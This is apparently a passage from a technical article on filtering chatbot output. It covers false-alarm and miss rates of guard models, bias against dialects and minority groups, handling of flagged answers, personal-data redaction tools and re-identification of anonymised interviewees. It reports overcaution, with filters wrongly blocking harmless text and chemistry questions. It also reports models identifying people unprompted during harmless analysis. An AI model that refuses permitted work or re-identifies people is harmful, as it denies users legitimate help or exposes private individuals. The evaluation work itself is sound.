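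Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. In their table, however, the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the other designs refused less than the new one. The new design is clearly cheaper to run, but its apparent gain in robustness is less certain because the lowest failure rate rests on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the failure rate of the design one row above in the table, testers would have found about two failures.

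A probe needs a model's internal numbers, so only the vendor can add one to a closed model. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe can keep working after a customer fine-tunes the model.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Because offensive answers are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even when its error rates are low. Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers and 1,000 of them are offensive. A filter with a 5% miss rate catches 950 and misses 50. If it also has a 1% false-alarm rate, it wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable answers. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged answers, or about 9%, are offensive.

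In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is offensive, the miss rate is $m$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Offensive answers caught | Acceptable answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 2.5% | 1% | 975 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |

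Halving the miss rate barely changes the precision, while a tenfold cut in false alarms raises it from 9% to 49%. The false-alarm rate of 0.05% in the last row is achievable for a narrow topic. Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of all traffic, including any justified refusals, so its false-alarm rate must be about that or lower. Offensive language is harder to filter with so few false alarms, because ordinary conversation is full of teasing, swearing and quotation.

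Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The filter in the first row is right about 99.0% of the time, but one that never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

### Models that make opposite mistakes

To compare both kinds of error, Hu combined seven public collections of harmful and harmless text into one test. Each contributes about 200 items, half of them harmful. They include toxic chat messages, statements about social groups, requests that only look dangerous, and descriptions of immoral acts. The models had to flag each item or pass it, and state how confident they were. These are the results for the general-purpose models, which had no special training as moderators:

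| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small, older models, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. But they show that a single score can hide whether a model tends to flag harmless text or miss harmful text.

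The exact rates also depend on which letter stands for which answer. The models chose A to flag an item or B to pass it. Hu swapped the letters in a check with four models and three of the collections. In 4 of the 12 combinations, the swap reversed which kind of error the model made more often. All four cases involved Gemma or OLMo, so OLMo's 54% may partly reflect a tendency to choose B.

Which model is best depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss costs $\lambda$ times as much, the average cost per item is

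$$R = (1-\pi)f + \pi\lambda m$$

When both errors are equally bad and at most 5% of the text is harmful, Hu found that OLMo had the lowest expected loss of the open models, even though it misses more than half of the harmful text. Using no filter may give a lower loss still, since $f$ is then 0 and $m$ is 1, making the loss $\pi\lambda$. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, OLMo is worth using only if a miss is more than about 213 times as bad as a false alarm. For GPT-4.1-mini, a miss must be more than about 76 times as bad. Both thresholds would be lower on ordinary traffic, because Hu's test contains many harmless items that resemble harmful ones.

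Hu also tested whether the models' confidence was justified. A model is *calibrated* if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. *Expected calibration error* measures how far it falls short. The program sorts the decisions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

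The six open models were all overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.126 and 0.368. Hu applied a simple correction, dividing the logarithm of the odds by a temperature $T$ fitted to half of the items, and tested it on the other half. The best values of $T$ ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. At 2.7, a confidence of 99% becomes 85%, and at 9.0 it becomes 62%. The correction reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, but it doesn't change any decision, since a score above 50% stays above 50%.

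A well-calibrated model can still be a bad filter. OLMo had nearly the lowest calibration error but by far the highest miss rate. Calibration also holds only for text with the same share of harmful items, a problem Hartmann and colleagues raised with Perspective's toxicity scores. If half the test items are harmful, a calibrated score of 90% means that 90% of items with that score are harmful. In traffic where one answer in 1,000 is harmful, only about 0.9% of answers with that score would be.

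Hu tested four dedicated guard models on all the collections except the one about immoral acts, which their policies do not cover. All four had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose models' average of 32.9%, and they were better calibrated on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed half. The other two, WildGuard and Aegis, were trained on data that overlaps with parts of the test.

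### Newer filters on clear-cut cases

Waibl and colleagues' BELLS-O benchmark covers 33 systems from 17 developers. They tested 23 on detecting harmful answers and 24 on detecting harmful requests. The answer dataset has 300 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones in ten categories, including self-harm, privacy and violence. The table shows ten of the systems, with rates averaged over five runs.

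| System | Type | Harmful answers detected | False-alarm rate | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | Chat model | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Guard model | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | Chat model | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Chat model | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard model | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial filter | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 |
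| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chat model | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Guard model | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | Commercial filter | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 |

The first five systems show no statistically significant differences in detection, so speed, cost and false alarms matter more in choosing between them. Qwen3Guard is about nine times as fast as GPT-5.2. Checking 1,000 answers one at a time cost 8.6 cents with Qwen3Guard and 95 cents with GPT-5.2, and processing many answers at once lowered Qwen3Guard's cost to about 1 cent. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and operators can choose whether to block controversial answers. Letting them through lowers detection from 95.8% to 88.8%.

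Qwen3Guard again led in detecting harmful requests, catching 94.9% with no false alarms, followed by gpt-oss-120b with 93.5%. Some systems did much worse on requests than on answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 92.1% of harmful answers but only 64.6% of harmful requests, perhaps partly because it was given the shortest prompt, which had worked badly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 20.3% of harmless requests.

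The false-alarm rates are much lower than Hu's, mainly because Waibl and colleagues chose unambiguously harmful or harmless examples, which excludes messages such as "you idiot" between sisters. Even a filter with no false alarms on 300 harmless answers could have a true false-alarm rate of 1.3%, the upper end of the 95% interval. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a filter with that rate and Qwen3Guard's detection rate would be right in only about 7% of its flags. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the best filters' flags would be mostly correct in everyday use.

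The harmful answers are also synthetic. In a first trial on harmful requests, Ministral 3B scored a suspiciously high 97%. A related Mistral model had written the synthetic requests, and after another model reworded them, Ministral's score dropped to 94%, while other systems' scores hardly changed. Waibl and colleagues concluded that Ministral had partly recognised the related model's style. They reworded the harmful answers for the same reason, but a Mistral model had written those originals too, so Ministral's narrow lead deserves some doubt.

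The collection of answers leaves out hate speech because models tended to agree with hateful statements without adding anything new. Its results are therefore better evidence about dangerous instructions than about insults.

### Errors that fall on particular people

A low average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for one group. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 filters added few refusals overall, but they wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of school and university exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. In a sample of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the filters blocked an additional 3.4%. A professional chemist would therefore get far more false alarms than other users. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same detection rate, which suggests that the small ones weren't capable enough in chemistry.

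Filters for offensive language often produce the most false positives for the groups they are supposed to protect. A classifier learns which words appear in abusive comments, and the names of minority groups appear in many of them. Suppose 10% of all training comments are abusive, but 600 of the 1,000 comments with the word "gay" are. A classifier that learned only from this word would give "I'm gay and I love gardening" a 60% chance of being abusive. Other words in the sentence lower the score, but the identity term can still push a harmless sentence over the threshold.

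In one item from Hu's test, somebody describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it as unsafe, while Gemma-2-9B correctly passed it. OLMo, which raised few false alarms, passed the statement about disabled children and public schools. A filter with a high threshold does not necessarily treat minorities better, since it may let through more abuse of them.

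Similarly, labellers who don't know a dialect may mark its ordinary expressions as rude, and the classifier learns their mistakes. This may help explain the overestimated toxicity scores for minority writers in the studies that Liu and colleagues cite, and the damage to African-American English in Xu and colleagues' steering experiments.

A filter's bias against speakers of a dialect would hardly show up in the usual test scores. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages from most users but 3% from speakers of a dialect, who write 5% of the messages. The overall false-alarm rate is only 1.1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 harmless messages is 63% for most users and 95% for speakers of the dialect.

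To find the bias, an operator has to measure false alarms separately on harmless text from each group, with labels from people who know the dialect. Hu's test does not break down errors by dialect or social group, so it can't show how much newer guard models share this bias. Adding harmless training examples that mention minority groups or use the dialect is a promising remedy, because rules defining harmless content had a large effect in Constitutional Classifiers, although that experiment was about chemical weapons.

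### What happens after a flag

A filter only produces a score, and the operator decides what happens when an answer is flagged. The simplest response is to *block* the answer and show a short notice. This is fast and works for any kind of content, but if the flag is a false alarm, the user loses the whole answer. If the filter checks text as it streams, the user may be left with half an answer.

The program can instead *regenerate* the answer, which means discarding it and having the model try again. This helps when the model produced an insult by chance, since the next answer will probably be polite. It helps less when the request tends to elicit insults, or when the filter wrongly flags a harmless topic, because the next answer will be similar. Repeated attempts also give the filter more chances to miss an offensive answer. If every answer to a request is offensive and the filter independently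 misses 5% of them, one will get through within ten attempts about 40% of the time. Operators should limit the number of attempts.

Another option is to send the request to a weaker model. This suits dangerous technical subjects, where a weaker model may lack the knowledge to do serious harm but can still help a chemistry student with homework. If the filter flags a harmless request by mistake, the user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Switching models makes little sense for offensive language, because even a very weak model can write an insult.

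*Human review* is the most careful response and the slowest. In the example with a million answers, reviewers would need 182 hours to check the 10,940 flags at a minute each, and they would read more than ten acceptable answers for every offensive one. This may be practical for forum posts, which can wait, but not for a live conversation.

Operators can also send reviewers the items on which a model is least confident. When Hu assumed that people would check the least confident half, the error rate on the remaining half fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. For OLMo it was still 24.7%, because the model was confident in many of its mistakes. Correcting the calibration with temperature scaling doesn't help, since it leaves the items in the same order of confidence. Reviewing half of all items is far too much work for most services, so the gain would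 be smaller in practice.

A developer can also withhold a model while it improves its safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive announced such a pause on November 30, 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development.

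The decision came ten months after Anthropic published the probe-based system, but the two are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues tested that system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and less capable model, and only with questions about weapons of mass destruction. A single answer that gets through can do more harm if it comes from a more capable model, so a miss rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for its successor.

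## Finding and masking personal data in finished text

*Redaction* means masking or replacing chosen parts of a text and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, "Call Ben on 555-0142" becomes "Call [PERSON] on [PHONE]". A filter that finds a phone number can usually redact it and keep the rest of the answer, whereas one that finds an insult often has to reject the whole answer. A redaction tool has to find each personal detail, identify exactly where it starts and ends, and leave harmless words alone.

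### From pattern to placeholder

Most tools start with patterns that describe the format of a piece of personal data. A pattern for American phone numbers might match ten digits, with or without brackets, dots, dashes or spaces between them. The match doesn't depend on the meaning of the surrounding text, so the pattern works as well in a poem as in an invoice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested Presidio, a free redaction tool from Microsoft that uses patterns for items such as US social security numbers and IP addresses. Presidio found all of both, in familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text. But each format needs its own pattern. Garza, Kotal and colleagues point out in *PRvL* (2025) that British phone numbers need a different one from American numbers.

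Some numbers, though not phone numbers, include a *checksum*, a digit calculated from the others. To check a payment card number, a program doubles every other digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, so it passes. Only about one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so the check removes most false alarms from order numbers and product codes.

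*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) advises running validity checks after detection rather than during it, because a card number with some digits masked fails the check, but an operator may still want to review it.

Names have no fixed format, so tools find them with a *named-entity recogniser*, a classifier that labels words as people, places or organisations. It uses context to classify "Jordan", for instance, as a person or a country.

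Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, describe how these parts work together. Suppose a company wants a language model to summarise this job application:

> Ben Carter, ben.carter@example.com. Ben drives a pallet jack. Reference: Ann Lee, 412-555-0142

The company already knows whose application it is, so the tool first searches for "Ben Carter", "Ben" and "Carter". It then uses patterns to find the email address and phone number, and the recogniser to find "Ann Lee". The recogniser may also mistake "jack" for a person, so the tool has a list of words it never treats as names.

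Some of these finds overlap. The search for Ben's name also matches "ben" and "carter" inside the email address. The tool sorts all finds by starting position, puts the longer one first where two start together, and skips any that overlaps one it has already accepted. It therefore masks the whole email address and not just the names in it. Finally, it replaces each distinct detail with a numbered placeholder:

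> [PERSON_1], [EMAIL_1]. [PERSON_2] drives a pallet jack. Reference: [PERSON_3], [PHONE_1]

The numbers in the placeholders let the language model distinguish the referee from the applicant. But the tool treats "Ben" and "Ben Carter" as different details, so the model may process the text as if it mentions three people. The company can keep a list of what each placeholder stands for and put the real details back into the model's reply.

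Other tools use a plain "XXXX", a random string or a realistic invented name. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) tested how much this choice affects programs that predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The best program scored 0.86 on the original documents and between 0.84 and 0.86 on the redacted ones. Labelled placeholders did slightly better than the other kinds, but the differences were about the size of the variation between runs. Losses can be larger when the task depends on a redacted detail. In a medical example, the tool turned "a 54-year-old female" into "a [DATE] female", which hides her age from anyone assessing her symptoms.

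### What patterns miss

Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on 100 invented résumés for warehouse jobs. All four also searched for the applicant's name.

| Design | Personal details found | Median time per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.2 ms |
| Presidio, with three added patterns | 100% | 37.6 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.2 ms |
| A bare name recogniser, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.5 ms |

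The patterns missed all 100 referees' names and nothing else. The 88.9% therefore depends on how the team built the résumés. Each has nine details, including one unknown name, so the patterns found eight of the nine. A résumé with three referees would have 13 details, and the patterns would find only ten, or 77%.

The 100% result is weaker evidence than it looks. The team drew the referees from a list of five names, so the recogniser had to find only five unfamiliar people. The résumés are also short and almost identical in layout, and Yashwant and colleagues expect every design to miss some details in real text. The timings are more useful. The language model that receives the redacted text took a median of 9.12 seconds to answer, so the fastest design with a recogniser adds about 0.15% to the wait.

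### Why scores vary between tests

Presidio found every detail in the résumés but did worse elsewhere. In *Mind the Gap* it found 89% of details in familiar kinds of text and 78% in unfamiliar ones. In *Introducing Rampart*, Groot and Coristine (2026) report that Presidio found 65% on a test in seven languages, while Rampart, a rival tool that runs in a web browser, found 98%. Groot and Coristine work for the US government's National Design Studio, which built Rampart. Rampart also had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test. *REDACT* (2026) reports that Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

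One reason for the spread is that the tests differ on what a tool should find. According to Hsu and Berlin, some collections label a company's phone number as personal data and others don't, and they also differ on card numbers that show only the last four digits. One popular collection, AI4Privacy, labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport.

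Hsu and Berlin wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 kinds of number or address and had GPT-5 Mini relabel the AI4Privacy collection. In five categories, including passports and credit cards, the new labels dropped between 59% and 86% of the items marked in either set. Words that name the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54% of the texts that both sets marked but in only 0.24% of those that the new labels dropped. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the dropped items and agreed with the new labels 68% and 72% of the time. A tool may therefore score badly on AI4Privacy just because it doesn't label items whose category is unclear from the text.

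### Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 to find personal details with a single model. Anyone can download it, and it runs on a laptop, so the text doesn't have to leave the user's machine. It detects eight kinds of item: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates that relate to private people, as well as account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

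*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers built the filter from a small language model trained to predict the next token. They replaced its final layer, which scored every token in the vocabulary, with one that scores 33 labels. They also let the model read the text on both sides of each token instead of only the text before it. Privacy Filter reads a text once and scores the 33 labels for every token, without generating any text.

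A token can begin, continue or end an item, or form the whole item. These four positions, for each of the eight kinds of item, make 32 labels. A 33rd label, *background*, marks every other token.

Choosing the best label for each token separately can give an incoherent result. Take "Ben Carter called", with invented scores. For "Ben", the label for beginning a name scores 2.0, the label for a whole name 1.5 and background 0.5. For "Carter", background scores 1.2 and the label for ending a name 1.0. The separate choices would begin a name at "Ben" and never end it. The program therefore scores whole sequences of labels. Leaving out small terms for the start and end of the text, the score is

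$$\text{score}(y_1, \dots, y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_t(y_t) + a(y_{t-1}, y_t) \right]$$

where $u_t(y)$ is the model's score for label $y$ at token $t$, and $a$ is a score for moving from one label to the next. Impossible moves, such as from the beginning of a name straight to background, rule a sequence out.

A text of 20 tokens has about $2 \times 10^{30}$ possible sequences. The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the best one without trying them all. For each label at each token, it keeps only the best sequence that ends there:

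$$V_t(y) = u_t(y) + \max_{y'} \left[ V_{t-1}(y') + a(y', y) \right]$$

This takes at most 1,089 (33 × 33) comparisons per token. At the end, the program picks the label with the highest total and follows the stored choices back to the start.

An operator can also use the scores for moves to choose between precision and recall. The table adds a bonus for every move from one background token to the next. The word "called" is background in all three rows, so its own score doesn't affect how the rows compare.

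| What the filter masks | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben Carter" | **3.0** | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "Ben" only | 2.7 | **3.2** | 3.9 |
| Nothing | 1.7 | 2.7 | **4.1** |

A larger bonus makes the filter mask less, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. A penalty has the opposite effect. Privacy Filter has six settings of this kind, and operators can change them without retraining the model. They have to fine-tune it to change what counts as personal data.

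### How well Privacy Filter works

Tests of redaction tools often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, the *F1 score*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is close to 1 only if both are. On PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of invented texts in six languages, de Bourcy and colleagues measured a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.980, for an F1 of 0.960. On SPY, a collection of invented medical and legal questions, the F1 was only 0.545.

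Part of that drop comes from differing definitions of personal data. SPY labels only details about the person asking the question, so Privacy Filter loses precision whenever it masks somebody else's name. Privacy Filter also missed about a fifth of the details SPY does label, partly because the account numbers have unusual formats. Fine-tuning on 1% of SPY's training data raised the F1 to 0.879, and 10% raised it to 0.962. An organisation with unusual documents should therefore label some of them and fine-tune the filter before relying on it.

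Uppala (2026) found a similar gap in an independent test, reported in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*. The test used 32 collections and gave credit only when the filter marked exactly the right characters. Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.855 on AI4Privacy but 0.464 on SPY's medical questions. Presidio scored lower on both, at 0.431 and 0.273. GPT-4o, a larger model, scored lower than Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy (0.543) but higher on the medical questions (0.702). Across several collections, Privacy Filter averaged 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names.

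Uppala also measured scores near zero for names in Ukrainian and Persian, while de Bourcy and colleagues report 0.895 for Russian and 0.878 for Arabic. Much of the difference probably comes from the test texts. Uppala used a general test of name recognition, which probably includes many public figures whom Privacy Filter is meant to leave alone. Even in English, the filter scored only 0.40 on that test. De Bourcy and colleagues used invented texts full of private details. Neither result shows how well the filter would work on ordinary Ukrainian emails.

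De Bourcy and colleagues also tested how much the filter depends on a cue such as "my home landline number". The table shows its recall on short English texts.

| Detail | Cue before it | Cue after it | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Name | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Phone number | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Postal address | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

An email address is recognisable by its @ sign, but a string of digits could mean many different things. The filter can use a cue before or after a number, but it does much better when the cue comes before. Even with a cue, it missed more than half of the postal addresses.

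The filter can also mask too much. In OpenAI's demonstration email, it hides the sender's name, email address and phone number, but also a product launch date and a project file's reference number, neither of which is obviously personal. Whether to hide them depends on who will read the email, which isn't clear from the email alone.

### RedactionBench and contextual integrity

*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests tools on this problem using 200 documents, such as contracts, medical records and emails, about half of them based on real sources. Tools must always mask *mandatory* details, such as passwords, while *contextual* details need masking only in some situations.

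A tool earns up to one point for each mandatory detail, depending on how much of it the tool masks. The score is the total points divided by the sum of mandatory details and penalty points. Masking a stretch of harmless text adds one penalty point, or two if the tool masks everything between two details. Leaving a contextual detail alone or masking all of it doesn't affect the score, but masking only part of it loses the tool a fraction of a point.

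Suppose a document has ten mandatory details. A tool masks eight completely, masks half of another and misses the last, so it earns 8.5 points. It also masks two harmless phrases and half of a contextual detail, for 2.5 penalty points. Its score is 8.5 divided by the sum of 10 and 2.5, or 0.68.

Privacy Filter scored 0.58, the best result for a small model of its type. Leading language models with file-editing tools averaged 0.71. Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people to redact parts of 48 documents. Their majority vote scored 0.77, while the leading models averaged 0.81 on the same documents. People lost points mainly by masking too much or marking the edges of the personal data carelessly. The scores may slightly favour language models, which helped prepare some of the labels.

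People masked 89% of the mandatory details and left 94% of the harmless text alone, so they largely agreed with the labels in those categories. They masked only 48% of the contextual details, but they weren't just guessing, since some people masked almost all of these details and others masked hardly any.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues explain this with *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. According to the theory, no kind of information is private in itself. Each setting in which people share information, such as a doctor's surgery, has rules about who may pass on what to whom. A patient expects the doctor to send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, so sending the same words to the employer would break the rules of the setting.

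This accounts for the 48%. The participants saw a document but did not know who would read it. A manager's name in a contract should probably stay if the contract is going to the other party's lawyer, but should probably be masked if a newspaper will print it. Some participants may have imagined the lawyer and others the newspaper. A better model couldn't settle the question from the same document, because the document doesn't show who will read it.

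### When the right answer contains a phone number

Developers have tested most of these tools on documents and on prompts that people are about to send to a chatbot. Masking a little too much in a prompt does limited harm, especially if the program can put the details back later. Masking a chatbot's answer can remove information the user asked for, such as a phone number.

*SpecEval* (2025) quotes examples from OpenAI's rules for when its models should share personal details. If a user asks for a public figure's office number, the model should not refuse on privacy grounds, but it should decline if the user then explains that they meant her personal mobile. If a user asks for the home addresses and card numbers of everyone at a company, a good answer withholds those but lists well-known employees with contact details that are already public. To apply the same rules, a filter would have to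 determine whose number an answer contains and whether it is public, which is difficult because an office number and a personal one can have the same format.

The filter also has to recognise details that the user supplied. If Ben asks a chatbot to correct a letter with his own address at the top, masking the address would spoil the letter without protecting anyone's privacy.

A short answer may lack the cue that the filter needs. If a user asks "What's Ben's number?" and the model answers "555-0142", the cue is in the question. The filter should read both the question and the answer, because Privacy Filter found 32% of phone numbers when it had no such cue. Streaming makes this harder because the words after a number haven't been generated yet when the number appears. The program has to hold the text back briefly or decide without them.

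Because most answers contain no personal data, most of a detector's flags can be wrong, as with offensive text. Hsu and Berlin allowed for this by setting their detectors' thresholds on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Their model only finds personal details, and another program decides what to do with them. This division would suit chatbots, because the second program could let through a number that the user supplied or that comes from an organisation's own contact page, and mask the rest. De Bourcy and colleagues mention that OpenAI has fine-tuned a version of Privacy Filter for its own use that distinguishes private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence, but they give no error rates for it. RedactionBench can't supply them, because it scores each document without a user's question or any earlier conversation.

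### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the chatbot began to answer questions about him, then deleted the text and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response." Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the output whenever one of these names appeared.

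The list may have started with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had generated false statements that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed misconduct at a company. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also generated a false accusation of sexual harassment against Turley, a law professor. *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that Zittrain, a Harvard professor, had not asked for a block and didn't know the reason for it. OpenAI did not explain the list, except to say that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake. It removed that block within days.

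Like other word lists, the filter matched words regardless of their meaning. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, and the block on Hood's name stopped true statements about him as well as false ones.

The filter did not apply to developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, so it hid the names only in ChatGPT and did not amount to erasure under data protection law. Users also worked out several of the names from the gaps in ChatGPT's answers, which illustrates the CNIL's concern about lists of people who have objected.

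### Identifying people from what remains

A tool can find every name and number and still leave enough for a reader to identify somebody. Suppose a redacted interview is with a nurse who works on a children's ward and hears the cathedral bells from bed. The city has $N$ = 300,000 people. If 1% of them are nurses, 5% of nurses work on children's wards and 2% of residents live that close to the cathedral, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit is

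$$N p_1 p_2 p_3 = 300{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 3$$

One more detail, such as a recent marathon, may leave only one person. These numbers are invented, but *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans.

Following up such clues used to take skill and patience. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after redacting some details. In 24 of the interviews, the scientist discussed published work. A language model with web search found the exact publication for six of them, and each interview took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of these publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and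 that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Most guesses about those interviews could not be checked, because Anthropic has not published the interviewees' identities. Wen and Li therefore had a language model write 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves on a public forum and linked to web pages about their work. They removed all personal names and asked models to identify each person. The five best setups named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. Without searching the web, three models could still identify 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

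Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 interviews, chosen from those that at least one setup had solved. The table shows the average success rate across 12 setups.

| Defence | Characters changed | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| Names removed, nothing else | | 75.1% |
| Presidio also masks other named items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Masking details that earlier searches had exploited | 2.64% | 35.1% |
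| Replacing details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio's masking, the most successful model still identified 85.3% of the people. Presidio looks for items such as the names of places and organisations, but the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and the years it took. These rates overestimate the risk for the general public, because everyone in the test had a public web page and the sample left out the hardest interviews. The ranking of the defences should hold more widely, since they were all tested on the same interviews.

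The better defences change the meaning of the text. False details protected people about as well as targeted masking, but a researcher reading the interview can't tell which facts are still true. Some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which a program first tries to identify the speaker and then rewrites the details that made this possible.

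Instructing the models not to identify anyone reduced the average success rate to 21.6%, but that doesn't protect people from someone who runs their own model without the instruction. Checking answers only for names also misses identifying information, because 58% of the answers that withheld the name still described the person's distinguishing details. An output filter that masks names would have passed one answer that included two institutions, a field of research and an unusual type of lectureship, which would be enough for a reader to find the person.

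Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that models sometimes identified people during a harmless analysis, even when nobody had asked them to. A company that redacts customer messages before a model summarises them should therefore check the summaries too, because the model may put back a redacted name.

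## Correcting grammar and rewording offensive sentences

An editing program that corrects grammar or rewords an insult has to change the sentence itself, so it can spoil good wording or alter the meaning. A redaction tool, by contrast, can mask a phone number without changing the words around it.

### Tagging words or writing the sentence again

English has no formal grammar like the one for JSON, so developers train grammar correctors on examples. Each example pairs a faulty sentence with a person's correction. These correctors have two main designs.

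A *tagger* reads the whole sentence and assigns each word an edit from a fixed list, such as keeping it, deleting it or replacing it with a particular word:

| Word | Their | going | to | be | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | replace with "They're" | keep | keep | keep | keep |

To prepare the training data, a program compares the two sentences in each pair and finds the edits that turn the first into the second. The tagger's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right edit, added up over all the words.

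The other design, called *sequence-to-sequence*, treats correction as translation from faulty English into correct English. The model reads the faulty sentence and writes a complete new one, token by token. Its training uses the ordinary next-token loss on the corrected sentence.

A tagger leaves every word marked "keep" unchanged, but it can only make the edits on its list. A rewriter can make any change, but it also has to reproduce all the words that were already right. Most of its training consists of copying, and Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, note that such models tend to copy too much. Both designs therefore miss errors. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, describe the same weakness in small fine-tuned correctors generally, and note that large chat models change too much.

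### How often models make grammar errors

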